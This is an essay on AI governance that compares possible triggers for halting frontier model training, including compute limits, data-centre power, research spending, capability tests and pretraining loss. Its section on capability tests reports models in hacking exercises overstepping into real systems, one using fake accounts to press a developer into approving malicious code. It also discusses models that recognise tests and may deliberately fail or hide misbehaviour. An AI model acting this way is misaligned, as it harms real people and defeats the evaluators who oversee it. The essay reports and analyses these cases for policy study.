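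Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guesses that the pretraining run Anthropic has delayed until January will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, the same run would take 12 years on 10,000 hidden H100s, or 14 months on 100,000. Anthropic has not confirmed the figure, and nobody knows whether the first dangerous model will be that one, an earlier one or a much later one.

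A secret project that used all its chips on one model would also be unable to test its methods first. But it could copy published methods, or it might steal a finished model instead of training one.

Nesov's reply also weakens over time. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a model that takes 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP now would take about 1.7 × 10^26 in two years, and the 10,000 hidden chips could then train it in 16 months instead of 12 years. For much the same reason, Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They expect it to give governments time to prepare defences, and suggest restricting chip production, and perhaps large experiments, if governments need longer.

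## Would cluster size, power draw or training cost make a better trigger?

Cluster size and power draw give earlier warning than training compute, and outsiders can check them more easily, but neither shows what a site is doing. The cost of a training run mostly reflects its compute, but the price of compute changes. None of the three tracks danger better than a count of FLOP. A company's total research spending is more promising, though mainly for slowing research rather than stopping one very large run.

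The table converts between the measures for a run that lasts 90 days at 40% of peak speed.

| Training run | Chips | Power for computing | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP on H100s, 16-bit | 325 | 0.45 MW | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP on H100s, 16-bit | 3,250 | 4.5 MW | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP on H100s, 16-bit | 32,500 | 45 MW | $140 million |
| 10^26 FLOP on B200s, 16-bit | 12,900 | 27 MW | $83 million |
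| 10^26 FLOP on B200s, 8-bit | 6,400 | 13 MW | $42 million |

The H100 rows assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and network, and a rent of $2 an hour. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation of chips, performs about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second in GB200 servers, two and a half times as many as an H100. The power factors in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for tracking large data centres imply about 2.1 kilowatts per B200. Epoch AI also finds that AI chips cost almost the same per watt from one generation to the next. If rents follow that pattern, a B200 should cost about $3 an hour.

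The newer chip cuts the power and cost of the same run by about 40%, and using 8-bit numbers then halves both. Epoch AI believes most frontier runs already use 8-bit numbers. If a government had set a limit of 45 megawatts because a 10^26 FLOP run once drew that much power, developers could now do more than three times as much computation within the limit. The cost figures are even rougher, and those for the H100 are about twice what Heim and Koessler's 2024 assumptions gave.

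### Cluster size

Executive Order 14110 had a test for cluster size as well as its threshold of 10^26 operations. Anyone who owned a large enough cluster had to tell the federal government its location and computing power. The definition, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*, covered machines in one data centre, on a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations a second for training AI. The requirement ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

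Data Center Dynamics noticed that the order did not say which number precision to use. About 101,000 H100s reach 10^20 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but half as many are enough with 8-bit numbers. A cluster a third of the threshold size, running at 40% of peak speed, could perform 10^26 operations in 87 days. The developer would have had to report that run, even though the owner would not have had to report the cluster.

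A cap on cluster speed alone doesn't limit the size of a training run, because size is speed multiplied by time. A cluster capped at 10^20 FLOP/s could perform 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. A government could also cap the length of a run, but the two caps together would again be a limit on total FLOP.

The main advantage of a cluster test is that it can apply before training begins, since a developer first has to order chips and find a building for them. An inspector can also count chips without reading any code. But the count does not show what the chips are for. Heim and Koessler point out that the order's test covered hardware that could run models as well as train them. A halt triggered by cluster size could therefore shut down a service with millions of users even if no training run was in progress.

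Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests data-centre usage reports as a next step in regulation. If operators filled them in honestly, such reports could separate training from serving customers, but checking them would require the same unproven methods as checking a training run.

A cluster limit covers running models as well as training them, which is useful for some purposes because it also restricts a company that sets thousands of copies of a finished model to work on AI research. A cluster rule can also support a FLOP limit, as MIRI's registration rule for clusters above 16 H100s is meant to do.

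### What outsiders can learn from power

Large AI data centres are easy to tell apart from warehouses in satellite images. Epoch AI looks for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It then counts and measures the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat it can remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so this also gives an estimate of the chips' power draw in megawatts. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips are inside, it infers them from what the owner has recently bought.

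At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, the group counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Other estimates have ranged from 77% to 118% of a reference value, and the group thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, and the model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

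Paperwork often reveals a data centre earlier than satellite images do. Backup generators burn diesel, so most data centres need an air-quality permit, and the application may list the generators, the number of buildings and the owner. Developers also have to request a grid connection. In May 2026 New York's grid operator had pending requests for nearly 12 gigawatts, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A regulator who watched permits and building sites could therefore have a year or more of warning.

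This method still misses a lot. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten cited 15% earlier in the year, but that was a share of chips, not computing capacity. Epoch AI puts the largest sites first and warns that many below 100 megawatts may be missing. By the figures in the table, a 20-megawatt site could carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside.

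Outsiders may also know how much power a site draws and who owns it, but not who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for a particular building are often secret.

### Data-centre moratoriums

Governments have begun to limit data centres by megawatts, mostly for reasons unrelated to dangerous models. American localities had passed nearly 600 regulations and moratoriums on data centres by 2 December 2026, up from 28 a year earlier (Lansing 2026, *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?*). By mid-November, voters had decided 47 ballot measures on the subject that year, 46 of them limiting development (McCauley 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

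| Measure | Size covered | What it stops | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | Sites used for AI "at scale", or above 20 MW with high-power or liquid-cooled racks | Construction and upgrades | Announced in March 2026; not law |
| New York executive order | 50 MW | Some state environmental permits | Signed in July 2026 |
| Texas governor's order | All data-centre projects | State environmental permits | September to November 2026 |
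| Ohio constitutional amendment | Above 25 MW | Construction | Campaigners aim for the 2027 ballot |
| Mandan, North Dakota | 25 MW or more in total | Large data centres, or several together | Vote on 15 December 2026 |

New York's order was the first statewide moratorium. It pauses permits until officials have studied how data centres affect electricity, water, air quality and noise. The governor expects the study to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline. The order also exempts sites used mainly for research, an exemption that would be hard to include in a rule against frontier training.

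In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott stopped data centre permits on 21 September pending reviews by the grid operator and the state's water agency. He lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, and the state was issuing permits again less than two weeks later (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium until the legislature protects residents. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) quotes her complaining that data centres take water and electricity while local people have no say.

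The federal bill is different because its sponsors do want to slow AI. Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents it as a pause to ensure "the safety of humanity". The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would keep the ban in place until Congress had passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release. Those laws would also have to share AI's profits with the public, keep household electricity bills down, create union jobs and let communities reject a site. The ban could therefore continue after worries about safety had ended, or Congress could lift it without settling whether anyone can control advanced models.

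Even the federal bill would not stop any training run, because it bans construction and upgrades but lets existing sites keep operating. Epoch AI (2025) expected several data centres to need a gigawatt of power soon. A gigawatt site full of B200s could perform 10^26 operations in under two days using 8-bit numbers. The bill would stop American capacity from growing, which would matter more each year the ban lasted. It would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws.

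Local moratoriums would do much less to slow AI, because a company can build somewhere else. A moratorium that pushes a project to the next state can protect a town's water supply, but it doesn't address concerns about the model the company will train there.

### Could a power limit restrain training?

The megawatt figures in these measures happen to correspond closely to the compute thresholds in AI laws. A 20-megawatt site full of B200s could perform slightly more than 10^26 operations in 90 days with 8-bit numbers, and a 50-megawatt site about 3 × 10^26. These estimates allow for cooling and other overheads, which add roughly 20% to 40% to the power used for computing.

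The match won't last, because an owner who replaced H100s with B200s would get about 1.7 times as much 16-bit computing from the same electricity, and the next generation of chips should add to that. Better algorithms multiply the gain. If they improved sixfold a year, after two years and that one change of chips a megawatt would provide about 60 times as much effective computing as before, and a FLOP 36 times as much. The federal bill's ban on upgrades would prevent the gain from new chips, provided inspectors could get inside to check, but not the gain from better algorithms.

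A low compute limit could not be usefully expressed in megawatts. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP corresponds to less than half a megawatt on H100s. A bill that New York legislators passed in June 2026 has some of the lowest power figures in any of these measures, but even that bill defines a data centre as a facility that needs at least one megawatt, according to DLA Piper.

Mixed use is a worse problem for power than for chip counts, because data centres that store files or stream video also need a lot of electricity. To separate these from AI sites, the federal bill covers sites above 20 megawatts only if they can supply at least 20 kilowatts to one rack of servers or use liquid cooling. This would cover today's AI sites, since a rack of 72 B200s takes about 130 kilowatts. It would also cover the largest scientific supercomputers, which draw as much power per rack and use the same cooling.

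A developer could also divide its chips among several sites, each below the limit. The Mandan measure adds data centres together, and the federal bill adds up connected sites under common control. These rules work for buildings on one campus. Officials applying them to distant sites would have to know which ones belonged to the same project, which power readings don't show. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, but it warns that they may not be networked together.

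*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators could once track progress through its physical inputs, because larger pretraining runs needed scarce chips and energy. That method becomes less reliable as companies find other ways to improve their models. Anthropic's disclosure about 10^26 FLOP supports the argument. On B200s, a run of that size needs about 1% of a gigawatt site for 90 days, which nobody could identify in a satellite image.

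### Training cost

California's vetoed SB 1047 applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. An amendment added the cost condition after critics pointed out that computing would get cheaper and that 10^26 operations would then cover far more than frontier models (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). New York's original RAISE bill used the same two conditions. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own computing cost more than $5 million.

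A cost condition protects small companies, as intended, but in a halt it would loosen the limit over time. At the prices assumed in the table, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations on H100s with 16-bit numbers, and 2.4 × 10^26 on B200s with 8-bit numbers. The run in the table's last row costs $42 million, so a rule that required both conditions would not cover it. Falling prices would raise the permitted compute while better algorithms let developers do more with it.

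Companies that own their chips pay no rent, so the cost of a training run depends on how they account for the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, so the 45-megawatt H100 cluster in the table would cost about $1.7 billion. If the owner spreads that over four years, 90 days of training costs $107 million before electricity and staff. Over six years, the figure is $71 million, so the choice of period could decide whether a run crossed the $100 million threshold.

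SB 1047 avoided this by valuing compute at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. That treats owners and renters alike, but the regulator must first find out how much compute the run used and then multiply it by a price. This makes the cost test no easier to verify than a FLOP count, and adds possible disputes over the price.

The cost of one training run also doesn't show how much a company spends to learn how to do it. It excludes failed experiments and the training of any teacher model, such as the one used for DeepSeek-V3. A trigger meant to slow research should be based on those costs.

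### Regulating companies by their research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover companies instead of models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is illustrative. Legislators could count spending on compute alone, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

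One reason for the proposal is that training compute is getting harder to define. If models keep learning while customers use them, nearly all the compute used to run them might count as training. A large model might also invent a more efficient design, and legislators would have to decide whether a small model built to that design should count as large. They wouldn't have to settle either question if the rule were based on a company's budget.

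The proposal also covers dangers that don't come from a single model. A company might let a rival country steal an important algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run dozens of small models as a team that is as dangerous as one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier and that this group changes much more slowly than the models do, so legislators would need to revise the rule less often.

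Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the case for a trigger based on research spending, because a $1 billion threshold would still cover the company unless its research budget is far smaller than generally assumed.

A company might try to avoid the rule by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat firms under common control as one, and that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier. This is convincing within one country, but less so for a company that moves its research abroad or a state laboratory whose budget no foreign auditor can see.

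The paper takes more seriously the objection that models well behind the frontier might become able to help someone make a biological weapon. There could then be many dangerous developers, each small and on a low budget. The paper admits that it has no very good answer beyond strengthening society's defences and considering strict rules on who may use or possess such models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan mention duties ranging from publishing information to supervision as close as that of nuclear power plants, but they do not propose a halt. If their $1 billion line triggered one, a company just above it would have to give up even its smallest experiments, while a company just below it could still train several very large models. By the table's figures, $1 billion pays for 7 to 24 runs of 10^26 FLOP.

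Spending is better rationed than used as a trigger. Lifland and colleagues propose rationing each company's compute, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes a similar policy, in which governments cap the compute that laboratories use for research but let them keep serving customers.

Such a cap would have to be severe to slow research much. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, but that its research might be only about 1.9 times as fast because more chips don't speed up every part of the work. If the same relation held for cuts, halving a laboratory's research compute would slow it by only about 30%, and slowing it to a tenth of its speed would take a cut of nearly 99%. The estimate is rough, and nobody has tested it on cuts that deep.

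### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Early warning | Ease of checking | Drift over time | Link to danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run, if the developer reports its plans | Hard without access to the developer | Better algorithms | Loose; misses inference |
| Cluster size | Months, once the chips are on order | Fairly easy at known sites | Better algorithms | Shows capacity to train or run models, not which |
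| Power draw | A year or more for large sites | Easiest from outside, within a factor of about 1.4 | Better algorithms and chips | Weakest; includes ordinary computing |
| Cost of one run | Same as training compute | No easier than compute, plus a dispute over prices | Better algorithms and falling prices | No better than compute |
| A company's research spending | Up to a year, from budgets | Possible for domestic auditors, hard abroad | Slow for finding the leaders; fast as a cap | Tracks the pace of research; misses cheap imitators |

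Power draw is the most useful of the three measures for finding sites, but the least useful for deciding which training runs to allow there. A government that wants to stop runs above a certain size would do better to set the limit in FLOP and use permits, satellite images and a register of clusters to identify who could exceed it. This combination works for limits of around 10^26 FLOP and above, where a run needs thousands of chips, and becomes steadily less useful at lower limits.

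A government that mainly wants to slow research has more reason to limit each company's research compute instead of the size of single runs. It would then need to distinguish research from customer use on the same chips. A company could disguise experiments as customer traffic, and an inspector who knew only the cluster's size and electricity bill could not detect this.

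## Would tests of what a model can do make a better trigger?

Capability tests are better than compute at showing that a model is dangerous, but they provide much weaker evidence that a model is safe. A model that breaks into a well-protected network clearly has that ability, however little compute its developer used. But a failed attempt may only mean that the model needed more time, better tools or another try. The tests also can't be run until a model exists, so a capability trigger can't stop a developer from building the first dangerous one.

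### The case for testing ability

Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that capability thresholds are a practical compromise. Its example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a deadly, contagious pathogen, which is only a step away from the harm itself. Limits on risk itself would be more direct, like the maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour that aviation regulators set, but AI regulators don't have comparable accident records to work from. The Forum would use compute only to decide which models to examine more closely. It has an interest in this conclusion because it represents companies that write their own capability thresholds, though Heim and Koessler reached a similar conclusion.

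A capability trigger also still covers the same abilities when algorithms improve. If a developer learns to train a model that hacks equally well with a tenth of the compute, the new model may fall below a compute limit, but it would still break a rule against models that can hack hardened networks. Testers can also let a model run for as long as an attacker would, so the tests can measure gains from inference compute that a limit on training compute leaves out.

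### The British hacking tests of 2026

AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has models attack them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it. AISI concluded that the gains were not confined to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

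The network in "The Last Ones" was small and weakly defended, and AISI warned that such ranges would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. It spent five months on a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. This network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

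| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. Britain's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

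The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The network had no human defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models did original security research that AISI had not seen in its ranges before. That is a fair description of the models' technical skill, but the test doesn't show that they would do as well against a company whose staff were watching for intruders.

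AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its launch, and published the results on 1 December. By then, customers were already using both Astra models, with safeguards on. A compute trigger could have given a warning before OpenAI trained either model.

But a compute threshold would have been vaguer. Even if OpenAI had published its training figures, a regulator who wanted to stop GPT-6 Astra and allow GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to know in advance how much compute a model needs before it can break into the network. AISI's surprise suggests that nobody knew. A low threshold such as the EU's would probably have flagged all three models without showing which of them could do it.

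Different versions of one model can also differ in ability. A later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. Unless Anthropic did a great deal of extra training between the two versions, their compute totals would be almost the same.

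### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" threshold for hacking that a model can reach in either of two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI ran early tests on its unreleased model Astra and announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It then tested its safeguards and security controls more heavily, so that they would be fit for releasing a model with these abilities. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the company went on to release GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. Crossing the threshold therefore led to more protection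 rather than a halt, and OpenAI itself judges when its pledge to halt development applies.

A company that sets its own trigger can change it as its models approach the threshold. Anthropic has loosened its 2023 promise to pause. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin says the third version of its policy drops the company's promise to slow or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the criticism and reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

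Both companies have slowed down anyway. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), they reported reducing reinforcement learning after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. But managers made those decisions after something had gone wrong. For a capability trigger to halt development reliably, a government would itself have to define the capability and choose someone other than the developer to decide when a model has it.

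### Do the results come too late?

MIRI and other advocates of compute limits object that a dangerous model may already exist by the time anyone tests it. Several incidents in 2026 happened during testing. AISI asked another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

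Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems. The testers had told the models they had no internet connection, but had set up the tests incorrectly. One case happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search missed the relevant records. Better isolation would probably have prevented all of these incidents, and AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. The incidents still show that a model can do harm while testers are deciding whether it is dangerous.

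Reviewing the results takes time too. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for models that might automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed that threshold. If the threshold had been the trigger for a halt, Anthropic and METR could have spent almost four months disagreeing about whether work should have stopped.

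Testing saved copies of a model during training could give earlier warning. The two versions of Mythos Preview suggest how much such tests could reveal. Tests on the first version showed that it could take over a small company network, but not that a later version would complete "Cooling Tower". Both versions could already work as agents, but a copy saved in the middle of pretraining can't. Testers would have to give it some post-training first, or they would underestimate it. Each round of testing would take time and compute, and the warning would lose much of its value unless the developer waited for the results before training further.

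Outsiders can do some of this work before release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering the agents they use internally. Testing before release addresses misuse by customers, but the company's own staff may already be using the model by then.

Forecasts could give warning even before training. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks models can complete, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models beat its projections again, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

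Errors of this size would make an early-warning threshold hard to set. Suppose a government needs six months to prepare for a dangerous ability, and *d* is the doubling time in months. The trigger should go off while models are still short of the dangerous level by a factor of

2^(6/*d*)

This factor is about 1.7 with the November estimate and 2.4 with the February estimate. If the February estimate was right, a government that had relied on the November one would have had about three and a half months to prepare instead of six.

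AISI's forecast extends a trend across many models. Using smaller training runs to predict what one large run will produce is a different problem, and MIRI notes that scaling laws predict loss, not real-world abilities. Anthropic's August report lists sudden changes in ability with scale among the limits of its risk assessment. Early tests and forecasts can therefore give some warning, but not enough to rely on if the harm from a single miss would be irreversible.

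### What a failed test leaves open

A developer that wants to continue under a capability trigger has to show that its model lacks the capability in question, and a series of failed attempts leaves a lot of doubt about that. A model that completes an attack a quarter of the time will fail ten independent attempts in a row about 6% of the time. Testers might then conclude that the model was harmless, but an attacker could keep trying.

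A test that a model passes easily can't show how much more the model could do. By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was completing more than 80% of the tasks METR used to measure how long a job a model can handle. METR estimated that the model had an even chance of completing a 12-hour task, but the uncertainty range for that length went up to 60 hours. Harder tests take a lot of skilled work to make. Timing two experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

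Hacking tests have the same problem. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test, so that test can no longer measure improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a harder set of challenges that still can. Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated "Hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any rated "Elite".

Anthropic's best tests of automated research had become too easy by August, which left the company less confident in its "low" risk rating, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary. In its previous report in February, Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence,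 including its own tests.

Scores also depend on how much effort testers put in, since models hack better when they can use more tokens. A law based on such tests would have to specify how many tokens and attempts the model gets and which tools it can use, and a determined attacker could give it more of all three.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In a 2026 study of simulated situations, Anthropic took its main examples from runs in which the model did not mention being tested, but accepted that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. Anthropic and AISI also disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have realised that it was a test.

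A model's awareness of being tested affects some tests more than others. A model can't fake a successful break-in, but it could deliberately fail or hide its bad habits. Tests of ability are therefore more trustworthy than tests of whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape, and that training may just have taught models to do well on the tests companies use.

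METR reviewed Anthropic's August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. If their reasoning is right, the reassurance will weaken as models improve, and it already depends on showing what models can't do, which tests do least well.

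### Which mistakes each trigger makes

A compute limit stops some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones, and it misses more every year as algorithms improve. A capability trigger raises fewer false alarms, because a successful attack in a test shows that the model has the ability. It can still stop useful models, since the skills that let a model break into a network also help defenders find and repair flaws. It misses dangerous models when tests are too easy, too short or aimed at the wrong danger, or when models hide what they can do.

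The balance between misses and false alarms also depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a government must prove that a model is dangerous before stopping it, weak tests let dangerous models through. Weak tests lead to false alarms if the developer must instead rule out danger, as OpenAI tried and failed to do with Astra. As models become too capable for the tests, fewer developers will be able to rule out danger, and a trigger that requires them to do so would halt nearly all frontier models, much as a low compute limit would.

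How much a late test result matters depends on the danger. If the worry is that customers will misuse a model, a test before release is early enough, because the company can still add safeguards or keep the model to itself. These measures help only for a limited time, because open-weight models with similar abilities may follow. AISI found that open-weight models were less far behind on hacking tests than in 2025, when they trailed by 6 to 10 months, though it could not say whether they would match the latest jumps as quickly. If the worry is theft or loss of control, the harm can begin before anyone has run the test, and only a trigger that applies before or during training can prevent it.

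## Is there a useful measure between raw compute and tested ability?

Effective compute, pretraining loss and capability indexes all track a model's ability more closely than raw compute does. But raw compute is easier to know in advance, compare between companies and protect from manipulation. Pretraining loss is the most promising of the three as a trigger for a halt, because a developer can forecast it before a training run and measure it during the run. Its main weakness is that it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress of 2024 and 2025.

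### Effective compute

Effective compute is the number of FLOP that an older reference method would have needed to get the same result. It rises when a developer uses more compute or better methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which three times the compute and three times the efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup".

A developer can read effective compute off the reference method's scaling law, by finding the compute at which that method would reach the new model's loss. Solving the law for compute gives:

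effective compute = (constant / (loss − floor))^(1/α)

Effective compute measured from pretraining loss is just that loss converted into FLOP. With the Chinchilla paper's scaling exponent α of about 0.15, a 10% cut in the loss above the floor doubles effective compute, and a 19% cut quadruples it.

Anthropic used effective compute to decide when to test its models. Early versions of its policy called for new tests when effective compute had grown fourfold since the last full round or a fixed time had passed, whichever came first. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the fixed time from three months to six, because one round had finished three days late and it wanted to avoid rushed tests (Anthropic 2026). In the LessWrong discussion *anthropic rewrote its rsp*, a critic objected that the company had promised only to check "routinely" whether a new round was due.

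Under the first policy, tests were also supposed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous ability. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict this safety buffer with confidence and that it had relied on rough predictions instead.

A twofold error in measuring effective compute does little harm to a testing schedule, because it only moves the next test forward or back. Under a halt, the same error could decide whether a training run is allowed. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP of effective compute and a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If its methods are three times as efficient as the reference, the run counts as 6 × 10^25 and can go ahead, but if they are six times as efficient, it counts as 1.2 × 10^26 and can't. Published estimates of a single year's efficiency gain differ by more than a factor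 of two, and each company would have its own reference method, which it would probably want to keep secret.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy around published Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all the models it has deployed. The ninefold example comes from the July version, where it helps define a threshold for how fast AI is improving.

### OpenAI's case for limiting loss

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To measure its loss, testers take text that the model has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Then:

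loss = −(average of ln(probability of the right token))

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) argued that all developers should track this number, and published OpenAI's own figures for the first time. OpenAI has tracked it privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The perplexities below are calculated on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

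| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects "transformative capabilities" |

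KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) summarises the argument for perplexity. Models soon get nearly perfect scores on most benchmarks, but perplexity has stayed usable for years, and new abilities have kept appearing as it fell. Soon after OpenAI's staff switched to a model that scored about 0.76 on this measure, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a Slack thread. Pachocki thinks AI research could see a similar burst as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

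Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would cross a limit only after a milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki's essay specifies neither a first limit nor a start date.

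Loss has two advantages as a measure for a halt. If a developer finds a way to reach the forbidden loss with a tenth of the compute, the new run would still break a loss limit, even though it could stay under a compute limit. Inspectors could also measure loss on a copy of the model saved partway through pretraining, without the post-training that most capability tests require.

However, loss can't be used to predict which abilities will appear. In a post reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had predicted which capabilities would come at which point on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI itself found out what its 0.76 model could do by using it.

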